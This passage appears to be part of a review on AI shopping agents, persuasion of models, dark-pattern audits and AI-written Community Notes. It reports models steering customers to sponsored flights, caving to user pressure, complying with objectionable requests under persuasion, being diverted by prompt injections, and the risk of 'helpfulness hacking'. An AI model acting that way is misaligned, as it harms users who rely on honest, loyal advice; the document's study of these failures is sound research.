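Suppose the flights cost $600 and $1,350. The extra $750 is a quarter of the wealth of someone with $3,000, but under 0.4% for someone with $200,000. The website earns $13.50 from the expensive ticket at a 1% commission and $270 at 20%. Most models recommended the sponsor less often when the customer's loss was larger, but they responded less consistently to the commission. They seem to have followed the instruction by default and held back when the harm was obvious, rather than calculating the company's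 profit. Even when the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

In the main experiment, the models had to infer wealth from the customer's job and reason for travelling. Overall, they recommended the sponsored flight to apparently wealthy customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 but only two for Claude Opus 4.5. Wealth may not explain the whole gap, because the wealthy customers were mostly travelling for pleasure, for example to a concert, while the poorer ones had urgent family or work problems.

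Reasoning before answering raised the rate by 17.5 points for wealthy customers and lowered it by 9 points for poorer ones, though the drop could be due to chance. In simulated marketplaces, Li and colleagues found that more reasoning made an agent much better at resisting a shop's steering. Reasoning protects customers less dependably when the agent's own operator does the steering, perhaps because the model uses it to work out which customers can afford to pay more.

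### What a test with instructed models shows

The results show that many models will favour a sponsor after a mild request from the company running them. This is partly because developers train models to prioritise the system prompt over the user's messages. The results don't show that any travel site has made such a request. They also concern an agent run by the platform, and a booking site can't write the system prompt of a traveller's own agent.

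A real product could behave better than the experiment suggests if its provider sells adverts beside the answer and never mentions them to the model. It could also behave worse, because a provider might remove unsponsored flights before the model receives the list, and then even a model that puts the user's interests first would give bad advice. Wu and colleagues point out that companies need satisfied customers, which limits how far they can favour sponsors.

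Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on 12 models, most of which the original study hadn't tested. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. The exact rates are sensitive to how the answers are graded. The first attempt produced a rate of 4.7% because the model grading the answers ran out of space before it gave a verdict.

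When the user asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, the rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models. This defence takes little effort, but it worked in a test where the model was given both flights. A table can't include a flight that the website has withheld from the model. The user also has to know to ask for a table, and people who want an agent to handle the whole purchase may never read it.

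Companies could instead tell the model to put customers first. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many became less likely to recommend the sponsor, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. A company that wants its agent to serve customers therefore has to test whether the agent follows that instruction.

### Shadow principals

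In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work the principal can't fully observe. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply this idea to AI agents. The user appears to be the agent's only principal, but its developer, a platform or an advertiser may also shape what it does. They call these other parties "shadow principals".

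Users may not know when their agent also serves shadow principals. Someone whose agent buys a $29 bouquet can see the price and the flowers, but not the $24 bouquet the agent passed over. Stocker and Lehr also note that an agent that serves people well earns their trust, which leaves them more exposed if it later serves someone else. Skilled users can protect themselves somewhat by building or customising their own agents, but most people will probably use whatever a company supplies.

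The economic argument has another problem. If agents read web pages in place of people, adverts on those pages lose their audience. Stocker and Lehr suggest that companies may then move their advertising money from websites to the developers of AI systems. Agents that ignore adverts would therefore give sellers a stronger reason to pay the agents' providers. Florists, for example, would compete partly on commission, and those that pay more would have less to spend on flowers.

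### One bouquet bought through two agents

Suppose a marketplace lists two equally good bouquets. One costs $24 and earns the marketplace a 5% commission, or $1.20. The other costs $29 and earns it 15%, or $4.35. An independent florist sells a similar bouquet on its own website for $22.

| Step | User-controlled agent | Platform-run agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding florists | Can search the marketplace and independent websites, some of which may be fake | Searches the marketplace, which has records of each florist's sales and refunds |
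| Choosing | Can pick the $22 bouquet, and its provider loses nothing if users pay a fixed subscription | Can pick the $29 bouquet, which earns the marketplace an extra $3.15 |
| Paying | Needs access to the user's accounts, which a shop may refuse | Uses the card already saved with the marketplace |
| Keeping data | The provider may learn what the user does on many sites | The marketplace adds the order to the user's shopping history |

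The platform-run agent may be safer against fraud, since the marketplace can check its sellers' records. But the marketplace has a reason to make the agent recommend the $29 bouquet. If a customer is worth $50 in future profit, steering is profitable as long as fewer than about 6% of the steered customers leave because of it. This steering is probably harder to notice than a pre-ticked box, which is visible on the page.

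A user-controlled agent acts in the user's interest only if its provider's income doesn't depend on what the agent chooses. If the marketplace paid the provider a 4% referral fee, the provider would earn $0.96 from the $24 bouquet and nothing from the $22 one.

Some products don't fit neatly into either type. In April 2025, Amazon introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), reports that Amazon made Buy for Me part of a broader agent, Alexa for Shopping, in May 2026. According to the brief, Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect its recommendations. This is evidence that Amazon has a conflict of interest, but not that Amazon has acted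 on it.

### Adverts in AI assistants

Advertising in chatbots began before agents became common. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that Bing Chat was already showing adverts, and that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe used people's chat histories to personalise them. Google brought adverts to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025 and expanded them to 11 more countries by December. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. Maier and colleagues cite reports that the adverts were earning an annualised $100 million or so within six weeks.

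When OpenAI announced the adverts, it promised to label them, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. If OpenAI keeps this promise, ChatGPT's adverts are very different from the hidden instructions in the flight experiment. Users can see whether an advert is labelled, but they can't easily check whether adverts influenced an answer.

Adverts are also harder to keep separate from answers in a conversation. *Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes research by Ali Makhdoumi and colleagues, including one at Google, on how chatbots could time adverts and embed them without interrupting the dialogue. When an agent completes a purchase alone, nobody sees an advert beside the answer. The provider can then charge users, charge every seller the same commission, or let sellers' payments influence what the agent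 chooses. Even a uniform commission gives the provider a reason to ignore sellers that don't pay it.

Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, quote Walmart's chief executive telling investors that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. Owens and Law, who campaign for stricter rules, treat this as a sign that Sparky serves Walmart's interests. It may be, but shoppers planning large orders may also be more likely to use Sparky, so the figure doesn't show how much extra spending it caused.

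### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

A user-controlled agent can offer an alternative to the shop's own agent only if the shop lets it in or the law protects its access. Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting publicly over such access since November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). In March 2026, Amazon won a court order that barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon customers' accounts.

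Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon sued Perplexity under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. Amazon argued that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser does far more than a traditional browser, which only displays pages, and pointed out that Perplexity itself had compared the assistant to an efficient human shopper. In its defence, Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout.

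On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order. Comet runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. On the evidence before the court, those servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's site, with the assistant as a tool. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

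Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court and also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that did not match how its own servers work. The accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling depended on how those servers work.

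The appeals court decided only whether to keep the temporary ban, so Amazon could still win the case. Amazon can also set conditions for agents in its terms of service. If large shops keep outside agents away, their customers will have to choose between shopping for themselves and using an agent whose provider has a stake in the sale. But Amazon's security concern has some basis, since a malicious page could mislead an agent with access to a customer's account.

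Perplexity's users also have to trust Perplexity. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports a lawsuit over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works properly. The claim is unproven and concerns privacy rather than paid recommendations, but an agent that follows its user across many sites can gather more information than any one shop can.

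### Disclosure, loyalty and audits

The simplest remedy is to make providers disclose who pays them. Under US guidelines, people who endorse a product should already disclose connections that could affect their credibility. In principle these guidelines cover agents too, but Genasci Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how regulators will enforce them. They also argue that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. Someone who learns that an agent earns commissions still can't tell whether a commission affected a particular purchase.

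They therefore propose a duty of loyalty like the one a lawyer owes a client. It would bind the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software can't own assets or answer to a court. Those companies would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- prevent the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm them;
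- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agrees to something else;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Existing law probably doesn't impose this duty. Courts treat software as an instrument of the person using it, which is also why Perplexity won its appeal. If the user is legally the one shopping, the provider can avoid both the shop's trespass claim and the obligations of a human buying agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that a new law or regulation is needed. Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would forbid agents from benefiting their providers in ways that harm the user, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

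Critics will probably object that nobody can specify loyal behaviour precisely enough for a language model. Owens and Law reply that if a company can't make its agent act in good faith, that is a reason not to release it. This seems too strict for ordinary shopping, where even an honest adviser must weigh price against quality. A narrower rule that payments must not change how the agent ranks products would be easier to apply. The Stanford proposal would start with fields such as healthcare and finance, so it might be some time before it protects someone buying flowers.

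A duty of loyalty also needs enforcement, and customers can't easily enforce it themselves because they rarely notice steering and lose little each time. The Stanford brief would require companies to report incidents in which an agent acted without permission, caused financial damage or seriously departed from its instructions. This requirement could cover an agent that books an expensive partner hotel against the user's wishes, but probably not one that buys a $29 bouquet on a $30 budget, because that agent has followed its instructions.

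Audits could detect the pattern across many purchases. Stocker and Lehr call for systems to measure whose interests agents serve, and an auditor could do this by assigning sponsors at random, as in the flight experiment. For example, the auditor could send an agent the same request for flowers 400 times, with one florist as the sponsor in half the runs and its rival in the other half. If the first florist won 60% of the orders when it was the sponsor and 45% when it wasn't, the payment would almost certainly be the cause, whichever florist had the better flowers. An outside auditor can't switch a provider's sponsors, so regulators would need the power to order such tests or to see the provider's contracts.

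## Attempts to persuade models by argument and social pressure

An agent that serves only its user and has picked the right florist can still be talked out of its choice. A rival florist's agent may argue for its own bouquet, other agents may disagree, or the user may object. The agent is sometimes right to change its mind, because it should respond to good reasons. Persuasion makes dishonesty more profitable only if pressure sways agents as effectively as good reasons do.

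### Separating evidence from pressure

*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) defines evidence as information that bears on the question, and pressure as a demand that favours one answer without adding a relevant fact. For example, a florist's agent gives evidence when it points out that a rival doesn't deliver to the customer's address, which the buyer's agent can check. It applies pressure if it insists that every sensible customer chooses its shop.

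Appeals to status or to the number of people who agree are harder to classify. A real botanist's opinion on a plant disease is evidence, and so is agreement among independent customers, but a person can be labeled an "expert" without being one.

Guo and Cui write four versions of each scenario: one with a relevant fact, one with a demand, one with both and one with neither. Suppose an agent puts the chance that a florist is the better choice at 40% with neither, 70% with only the fact, 55% with only the demand and 80% with both. The fact adds 30 points without the demand and 25 with it, an average of 27.5. The demand adds 15 points without the fact and 10 with it, an average of 12.5. For an agent that responded only to reasons, the demand's average effect would be zero. In tests on small open models, differences between models sometimes changed with the answer format or the control text,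 so a single persuadability score for a model is not very informative.

### When models give up an answer

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight current models 200 questions with the models' reasoning switched off. A scripted user then pushed a particular answer in three more messages. When the question had a correct answer, the user pushed a wrong one.

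| Subject | Conversations in which the model ended up adopting the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzles in which one clue disproves the answer | 6.4% |
| Puzzles in which it takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The models mostly gave way when they couldn't check the claim. On the harder puzzles, they adopted the wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they couldn't. The style of pressure made little difference. Plain repetition worked 15.0% of the time, slightly more often than fallacious arguments (12.9%) or emotional appeals (13.2%). Persistence also added little, since 84% of the final concessions had already appeared after the first push.

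The 77% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a model that endorses a user's own decision isn't necessarily giving up a better answer. But many shopping requests also have no checkable answer, so an agent looking for "a nice bouquet" may have little basis for resisting a confident florist. The experiment didn't test pressure from sellers, only from users.

The 1.3% for facts is far lower than the rate in the experiment on altered search results, where models gave up more than half of the answers they had known. The difference is probably due to where the false claims appeared to come from. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attributed the same false claims to different sources and found that four frontier models followed credible sources far more often than users. Results from a lookup tool were especially influential. A dishonest seller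 may therefore gain more by publishing a page of false claims than by arguing with the agent.

Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed a source more often when the prompt described the source as having a better record of accuracy. Reliability labels had little effect in the search experiment, perhaps because those models already accepted anything a search returned.

A model that resists users' wrong suggestions may be resisting suggestions in general. When half of the suggested answers were right and half were wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. Opus was harder to mislead, but it was also harder to correct, adopting only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructions to resist the user's opinion also made models less responsive to reliable sources. *Sycophancy Suppression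 Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that attempts to make models less compliant should preserve their ability to update on reliable information.

### Opposing arguments before a model judge

An agent choosing between two florists may hear arguments from both, as a court does. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested models as judges in 15 real appeal cases from the US, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one human judge had dissented in each case, so competent lawyers could defend either side.

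Four models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates, each up to 300 words long. In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference. Stronger advocates won about 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on which of 20 model set-ups was judging.

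Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order of the parties, which has no legal significance. In another test, they gave each judge a single argument against the verdict it had reached from the facts alone. They did this once without showing the judge its first verdict and once as a reply to that verdict. The table shows five of the 20 set-ups.

| Judge | Better advocate's win rate in the most one-sided pairing | Verdict changed when the parties swapped order | Verdict changed after one opposing argument | Verdict changed when the argument came as a reply |
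|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the parties swapped order. It probably couldn't tell the stronger argument from the weaker one, so the better advocate gained little, which makes the model look like the most independent judge in the first column. When it heard only one side, it usually agreed with that side.

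Claude Sonnet 4.5's results most clearly separate the effect of argument from that of social pressure. The opposing argument changed 11% of the model's verdicts when it appeared with the facts, and 55% when a user presented it as a reply. The legal content was the same, so the increase must come from the form of the conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Presenting both sides largely removes this problem because there is no single user position to agree with.

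What made an argument effective is less clear. Legal content played some part. When an advocate argued against a copy of itself that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case, the copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons. Its win rate ranged from 51% to 68%, and only one difference was statistically significant by itself. Making more points helped with all the Qwen judges but hurt with Gemini 3 Pro. Arguments that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied on its purpose, though advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them.

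It is unclear from human ratings whether the model judges rewarded good arguments. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the model judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, as the model judges consistently did. The cases had no agreed right answer, so the study can't show whether persuasion improved the verdicts.

If these results carried over to shopping, a florist could win orders over an equally good rival by paying for a better advocate. Hearing both sides would protect the buyer's agent from a one-sided pitch, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of the better advocate.

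### Pressure from other agents

Agents may also hear from one another. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer a question, showed them answers from six simulated peers and asked again. The peers gave no reasons. Models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time when the peers were split and 62.9% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

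The comparison is somewhat unfair to the helpful peers, because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. Even so, agents that only compare answers could lose more correct answers than they gain. Giving one peer a title such as "team leader" had a much smaller effect than unanimity. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally, so their public agreement can hide useful information.

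*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes longer attempts at persuasion in networks of 18 to 42 agents. One agent argued for a policy, such as a carbon tax, over ten rounds of posts and replies. In other runs, a second agent argued against it. The study covered 55 policy statements and four older models in 4,400 runs.

After each round, every other agent faced a question with seven possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer and calculated a belief score:

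*b* = Σ *pₖ* × (*k* − 1) / 6

Here *pₖ* is the probability of answer *k*, numbered from 1 to 7. An agent that gives 50% to "neutral" (answer 4) and 50% to "lean to agree" (answer 5) scores about 0.58. The score reflects small movements that would not show up in a single chosen answer.

When two persuaders argued opposite sides, each post that an agent saw directly from one of them was associated with a small shift toward that persuader's position. Over a whole run, these shifts added up to between 0.16 and 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1. Posts relayed by other agents usually had much smaller effects, though relays of the opposing persuader's message had a measurable effect in all four models. An agent can therefore spread a seller's message without being told to promote it.

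Influence weakened in some conditions, but the study doesn't identify a point at which it disappeared. A lone persuader moved 69% to 83% of agents by at least 0.10 in the four sparser networks, depending on the model, but only 22% to 52% in the densest one. The researchers suggest that other agents' messages drowned out the persuader. Agents in that network may also have had less room to move because nearly all of them started out agreeing. When two persuaders competed, average beliefs ended close to the view each model gave without any discussion.

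The agents rarely acknowledged these changes. Only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal of opinion and 12.4% stated a softening, so someone reading the posts would miss many of the changes. The experiment also can't show whether the agents responded to good reasons, because the policy statements had no correct answers and the persuaders could mix facts with pressure.

*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tests more directly whether an effect lasts, by checking an agent's opinion again after eight unrelated interactions. In two of the three models, changes of opinion lasted most often after an endorsement by an authority or an argument based on evidence. Social pressure that cites an expert may therefore be about as likely to have a lasting effect as an argument from evidence.

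### Persuasion towards forbidden or unwanted actions

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that familiar persuasion techniques made three reasoning models more likely to comply with requests they should refuse. Over 126,000 conversations, the techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that prompt injections using persuasion diverted six models from 25% of their tasks on average. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. In SearchGEO, hidden instructions almost never worked on search agents. The two tests used different models and tasks, but TRAP's results suggest that resisting one kind of injection doesn't make an agent safe from others.

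### Whether capable models are harder to persuade

In most of the persuasion studies, more capable models resisted better, but size alone doesn't explain the results. In the legal tests, one opposing argument changed 7% to 19% of verdicts by the large closed models and 29% to 93% of verdicts by all the others. The others included large open models from DeepSeek, so differences in training probably matter too. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters was 16.8 percentage points better at resisting persuasion than the 72-billion-parameter version.

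Reasoning helps most when it lets the model check the answer. With maximum reasoning, the two models that Yang and colleagues retested never gave in on a puzzle or an equation. On personal choices, Claude Sonnet 5 became less likely to endorse the user's decision, but GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed it about 90% of the time. In the legal tests, which had no definitive answer, reasoning had small and inconsistent effects.

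These findings seem to conflict with DECEPTICON, in which larger models and some models with more reasoning fell for more dark patterns, but the two kinds of test score incompetence differently. A weak model that can't check a claim tends to accept it and is counted as persuaded, while a web agent that gets lost is counted as having avoided the dark pattern. Greater capability can therefore improve one score and worsen the other even if the model gives in to pressure just as readily as before.

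Many dark patterns, such as pre-ticked boxes, involve no persuasion. GPT-5.1 rarely changed its legal verdicts in response to arguments, but in tests by Shi and colleagues it accepted every unwanted item in its cart until the researchers told it to check.

The two weaknesses probably overlap for urgency and social proof, which can also appear in a conversation. Researchers could measure the overlap by giving the same models the same false claim of popularity, once as a notice on a shop's page and once as a message from the seller's agent.

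## Agents that audit websites and correct false posts

Web agents can also check websites for dark patterns. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand sent one to the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. California law lets people ask a data broker what information it holds about them, and brokers must not make the process confusing. Some do anyway, for example by demanding more proof of identity than they need.

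### How the audit worked

The agent ran on GPT-5. On each site, it looked for the privacy policy, followed the instructions for requesting data and opened the request form to reveal every field. It entered made-up details where it had to, and stopped before submitting anything. It saved screenshots, page code and video. For each of eight dark patterns, it recorded whether the pattern was present, where it appeared and why it counted, so that a person could check the finding.

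Each classification depended on whether the design fell short of what a visitor could reasonably expect and how it got in the visitor's way. For example, a policy might invite requests by email or web form but give no email address, and put the only working form behind a link about opting out of data sales. The missing address would count as conflicting or hidden information, and the misleading link would count as a separate pattern.

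To test the agent, the researchers first had people examine 100 of the sites. People also found these judgements hard. On the first 20 sites, two annotators had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussing their differences, they reached 0.74 on the next 20.

The agent completed the request process on 81% of the sites, though its own software reported a higher rate. On the completed sites among the 100, 86.7% of its judgements matched the human ones. The published rates imply that a given pattern was present about 37% of the time, so an agent that always answered "absent" would have scored about 63%. The agent scored 70.8% when given only definitions of the patterns, and most of the improvement came from adding worked examples. Most of the traps in DECEPTICON worked on GPT-5, so a model that misses dark patterns while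 shopping may still find many of them when instructed to look for them.

| Dark pattern | Share of cases the agent found | Share of its reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steps | 91% | 95% |
| Unnecessary barriers, such as demands for identity documents | 86% | 91% |
| Instructions scattered across many pages | 73% | 62% |
| Hidden information | 41% | 85% |
| All eight patterns | 74% | 88% |

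The agent did best when the evidence was on a single page. It often missed information hidden in collapsed sections or disguised links, and it struggled to combine clues from several pages.

The agent examined each site only once, so we don't know how repeatable its judgements are. The 86.7% figure is also probably somewhat higher than the agent would achieve on new sites, because many of the worked examples came from the same 100 sites that Sun and colleagues used for scoring. Nobody checked the agent's judgements on the other 356 sites.

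Crashes and timeouts caused 27% of the failures to finish, and security barriers such as CAPTCHAs caused 26%. In another 24%, the agent reached the form but didn't reveal all of it. In 10%, it couldn't find a way to make a request. The researchers counted these last cases as failures by the agent, although some of the sites may have hidden the request page deliberately, so the results may leave out some of the worst offenders. Even so, of the sites among the 356 that the agent completed, it reported unnecessary barriers on 49%.

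### What cheap audits could change

The audit cost about $0.52 per site, or roughly $240 for all 456. A regulator could repeat it every month for under $3,000 a year, plus the cost of staff to check the findings.

Suppose a confusing request form saves a broker $5,000 a year because fewer people complete it, but carries a $20,000 fine. If inspectors examine 5% of sites each year and always spot the problem, the expected fine is $1,000, so the form is profitable. An agent that visits every site, completes 79% of them and finds 74% of the dark patterns would catch nearly 60% of offenders. The expected fine would rise to nearly $12,000, and the broker would do better with an honest form. But if the regulator fined only one in ten of the brokers caught, the expected fine would fall to about $1,200 and the confusing form would be profitable again.

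Brokers could also block the agent, for example with a CAPTCHA. CAPTCHAs have legitimate uses, so a regulator couldn't treat one as proof of guilt, but it could have a person check any site the agent failed to complete. Sun and colleagues similarly recommend that agents flag likely problems and people decide the borderline cases. About one in eight of the agent's reports was wrong, so fining companies automatically would punish some honest ones.

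### How AI-written Community Notes work

Correcting false posts requires someone to establish what is true. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, relies on volunteers for this. A contributor proposes a short note under a misleading post, usually with sources, and other contributors rate it. X shows the note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

X launched a pilot for AI note writers in July 2025 and admitted the first AI writer that September. According to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*, bots have to earn the ability to write notes and can lose it. They propose notes on posts that users have flagged or questioned, but only people rate the notes.

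Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the equation at the core of the system. It predicts the rating *r* that a person will give a note, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful:

*r* = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *fₙ*

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *iᵤ* is the rater's generosity, *fᵤ* is the rater's viewpoint, *fₙ* is the note's slant and *iₙ* is the note's helpfulness score. X displays notes with a high enough *iₙ*.

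Suppose *μ* is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and two opposing camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Ninety people from the first camp rate a note 1, and ten from the second rate it 0. The note's average rating is 0.9, but a slant of 0.5 explains all the ratings, so its helpfulness score is 0. A second note averages 0.8 in both camps. It has no slant and a helpfulness score of 0.3, so it scores higher than the first note despite its lower average. The real system also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

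### Volume and helpfulness

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street Institute, counts 93 AI-written notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. By May, eight AI contributors were writing half of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

X's own AI writer is now the largest contributor to Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. They work on Community Notes at X, but their writer is subject to the same quotas and human raters as everyone else's. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note from a human writer. This suggests that AI extends the system's coverage, though some people may have skipped those posts because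 an AI note was already there.

Three studies compared how often AI and human notes succeed. In one, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. In another, *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) also examined "collaborative" notes, which an AI drafts and then revises in response to people's suggestions.

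| Study | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | Collaborative notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% | – |
| Li and Bakker, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% | – |
| De and colleagues, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

The AI advantage in the first and third rows may come partly from the choice of posts, because AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned. In Li and Bakker's study, the AI notes usually arrived after the human ones and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, which lowered the AI notes' scores. When the researchers used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 compared with 0.18). Most people who rated both an AI and a human note on the same post gave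 them the same rating. AI notes therefore seem at least as helpful as human ones, but probably not twice as helpful.

### Whether the notes are accurate

A helpful rating is an imperfect proxy for accuracy. When *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used a language model to check the correctness of health notes that people had rated helpful, the model's assessment conflicted with the rating for 14.0% of them. Some notes were based on misreadings of their sources, and others drew broader conclusions than the evidence allowed.

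Direct evidence on the accuracy of AI notes is limited. In Li and Bakker's study, critical raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%). The AI notes cited somewhat more credible sources. Their clearest weakness was correcting posts that needed no correction, such as jokes. Critical raters called 36.6% of AI notes unnecessary, compared with 25.7% of human notes.

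Human raters stop some errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note, written during Donald Trump's second term, that said his presidency had ended in January 2021. Raters kept it off the site. But in October 2025, another bot proposed a note claiming that a new MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. X never displayed the note publicly, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the claim and later deleted the post. The bot eventually corrected itself.

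Before the pilot, Li and colleagues warned that AI writers might learn to produce notes that persuade raters without being accurate, which they called "helpfulness hacking". The design of X's writer makes this concern somewhat more plausible, because ratings guide almost every stage of its process. Miller and colleagues trained one of its models on what people had found helpful, and another predicts which drafts will succeed. A third checks new ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail. The writer also compares notes about images and videos with screenshots of their sources, which should catch some errors. But Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings, so their results can't show whether the notes have become more accurate or only more appealing.

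### Too few ratings, too late

A note usually needs about ten ratings before X will display it, and many never get them. AI writers increase the number of notes waiting for ratings, but they seem to use raters' time more efficiently. R Street Institute calculates that people gave AI notes 304 ratings for each one X displayed, and human notes 908. X's own AI writer wrote 52% of displayed notes but used only 22% of all ratings, partly because it deleted weak notes early.

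A shortage of raters can cancel out the benefit of better writing, as happened with collaborative notes. Revision made these notes more helpful, but only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second, and the median collaborative note had five raters. R Street Institute proposes adding AI raters, whose votes would count for less than people's. This would shorten the queue of notes waiting for ratings, but it would also weaken the human check that currently catches AI writers' mistakes.

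Speed matters because people who have already read the post and left won't see a correction. Research cited by Miller and colleagues found that reposts drop by 46% once a note appears. But according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If reposts follow the same timing as overall engagement, a typical note prevents 46% of the last 20% of reposts, or about 9% of the total. A note that arrived halfway through would prevent 23%.

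AI has made writing notes faster. When X's AI writer and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, the AI writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. But rating the notes still takes hours. R Street Institute found a median of 6.0 hours from proposal to verdict for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

More notes also don't help when raters can't agree. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes 60 notes on posts about a false election rumour. Fifty-one were accurate and AI had written some of them, but X displayed none of the 60. Most had plenty of ratings but weren't displayed because the two sides disagreed. AI notes on political subjects are still displayed more often than human ones (15.8% compared with 5.7% in R Street Institute's data), perhaps because they use more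 neutral language.

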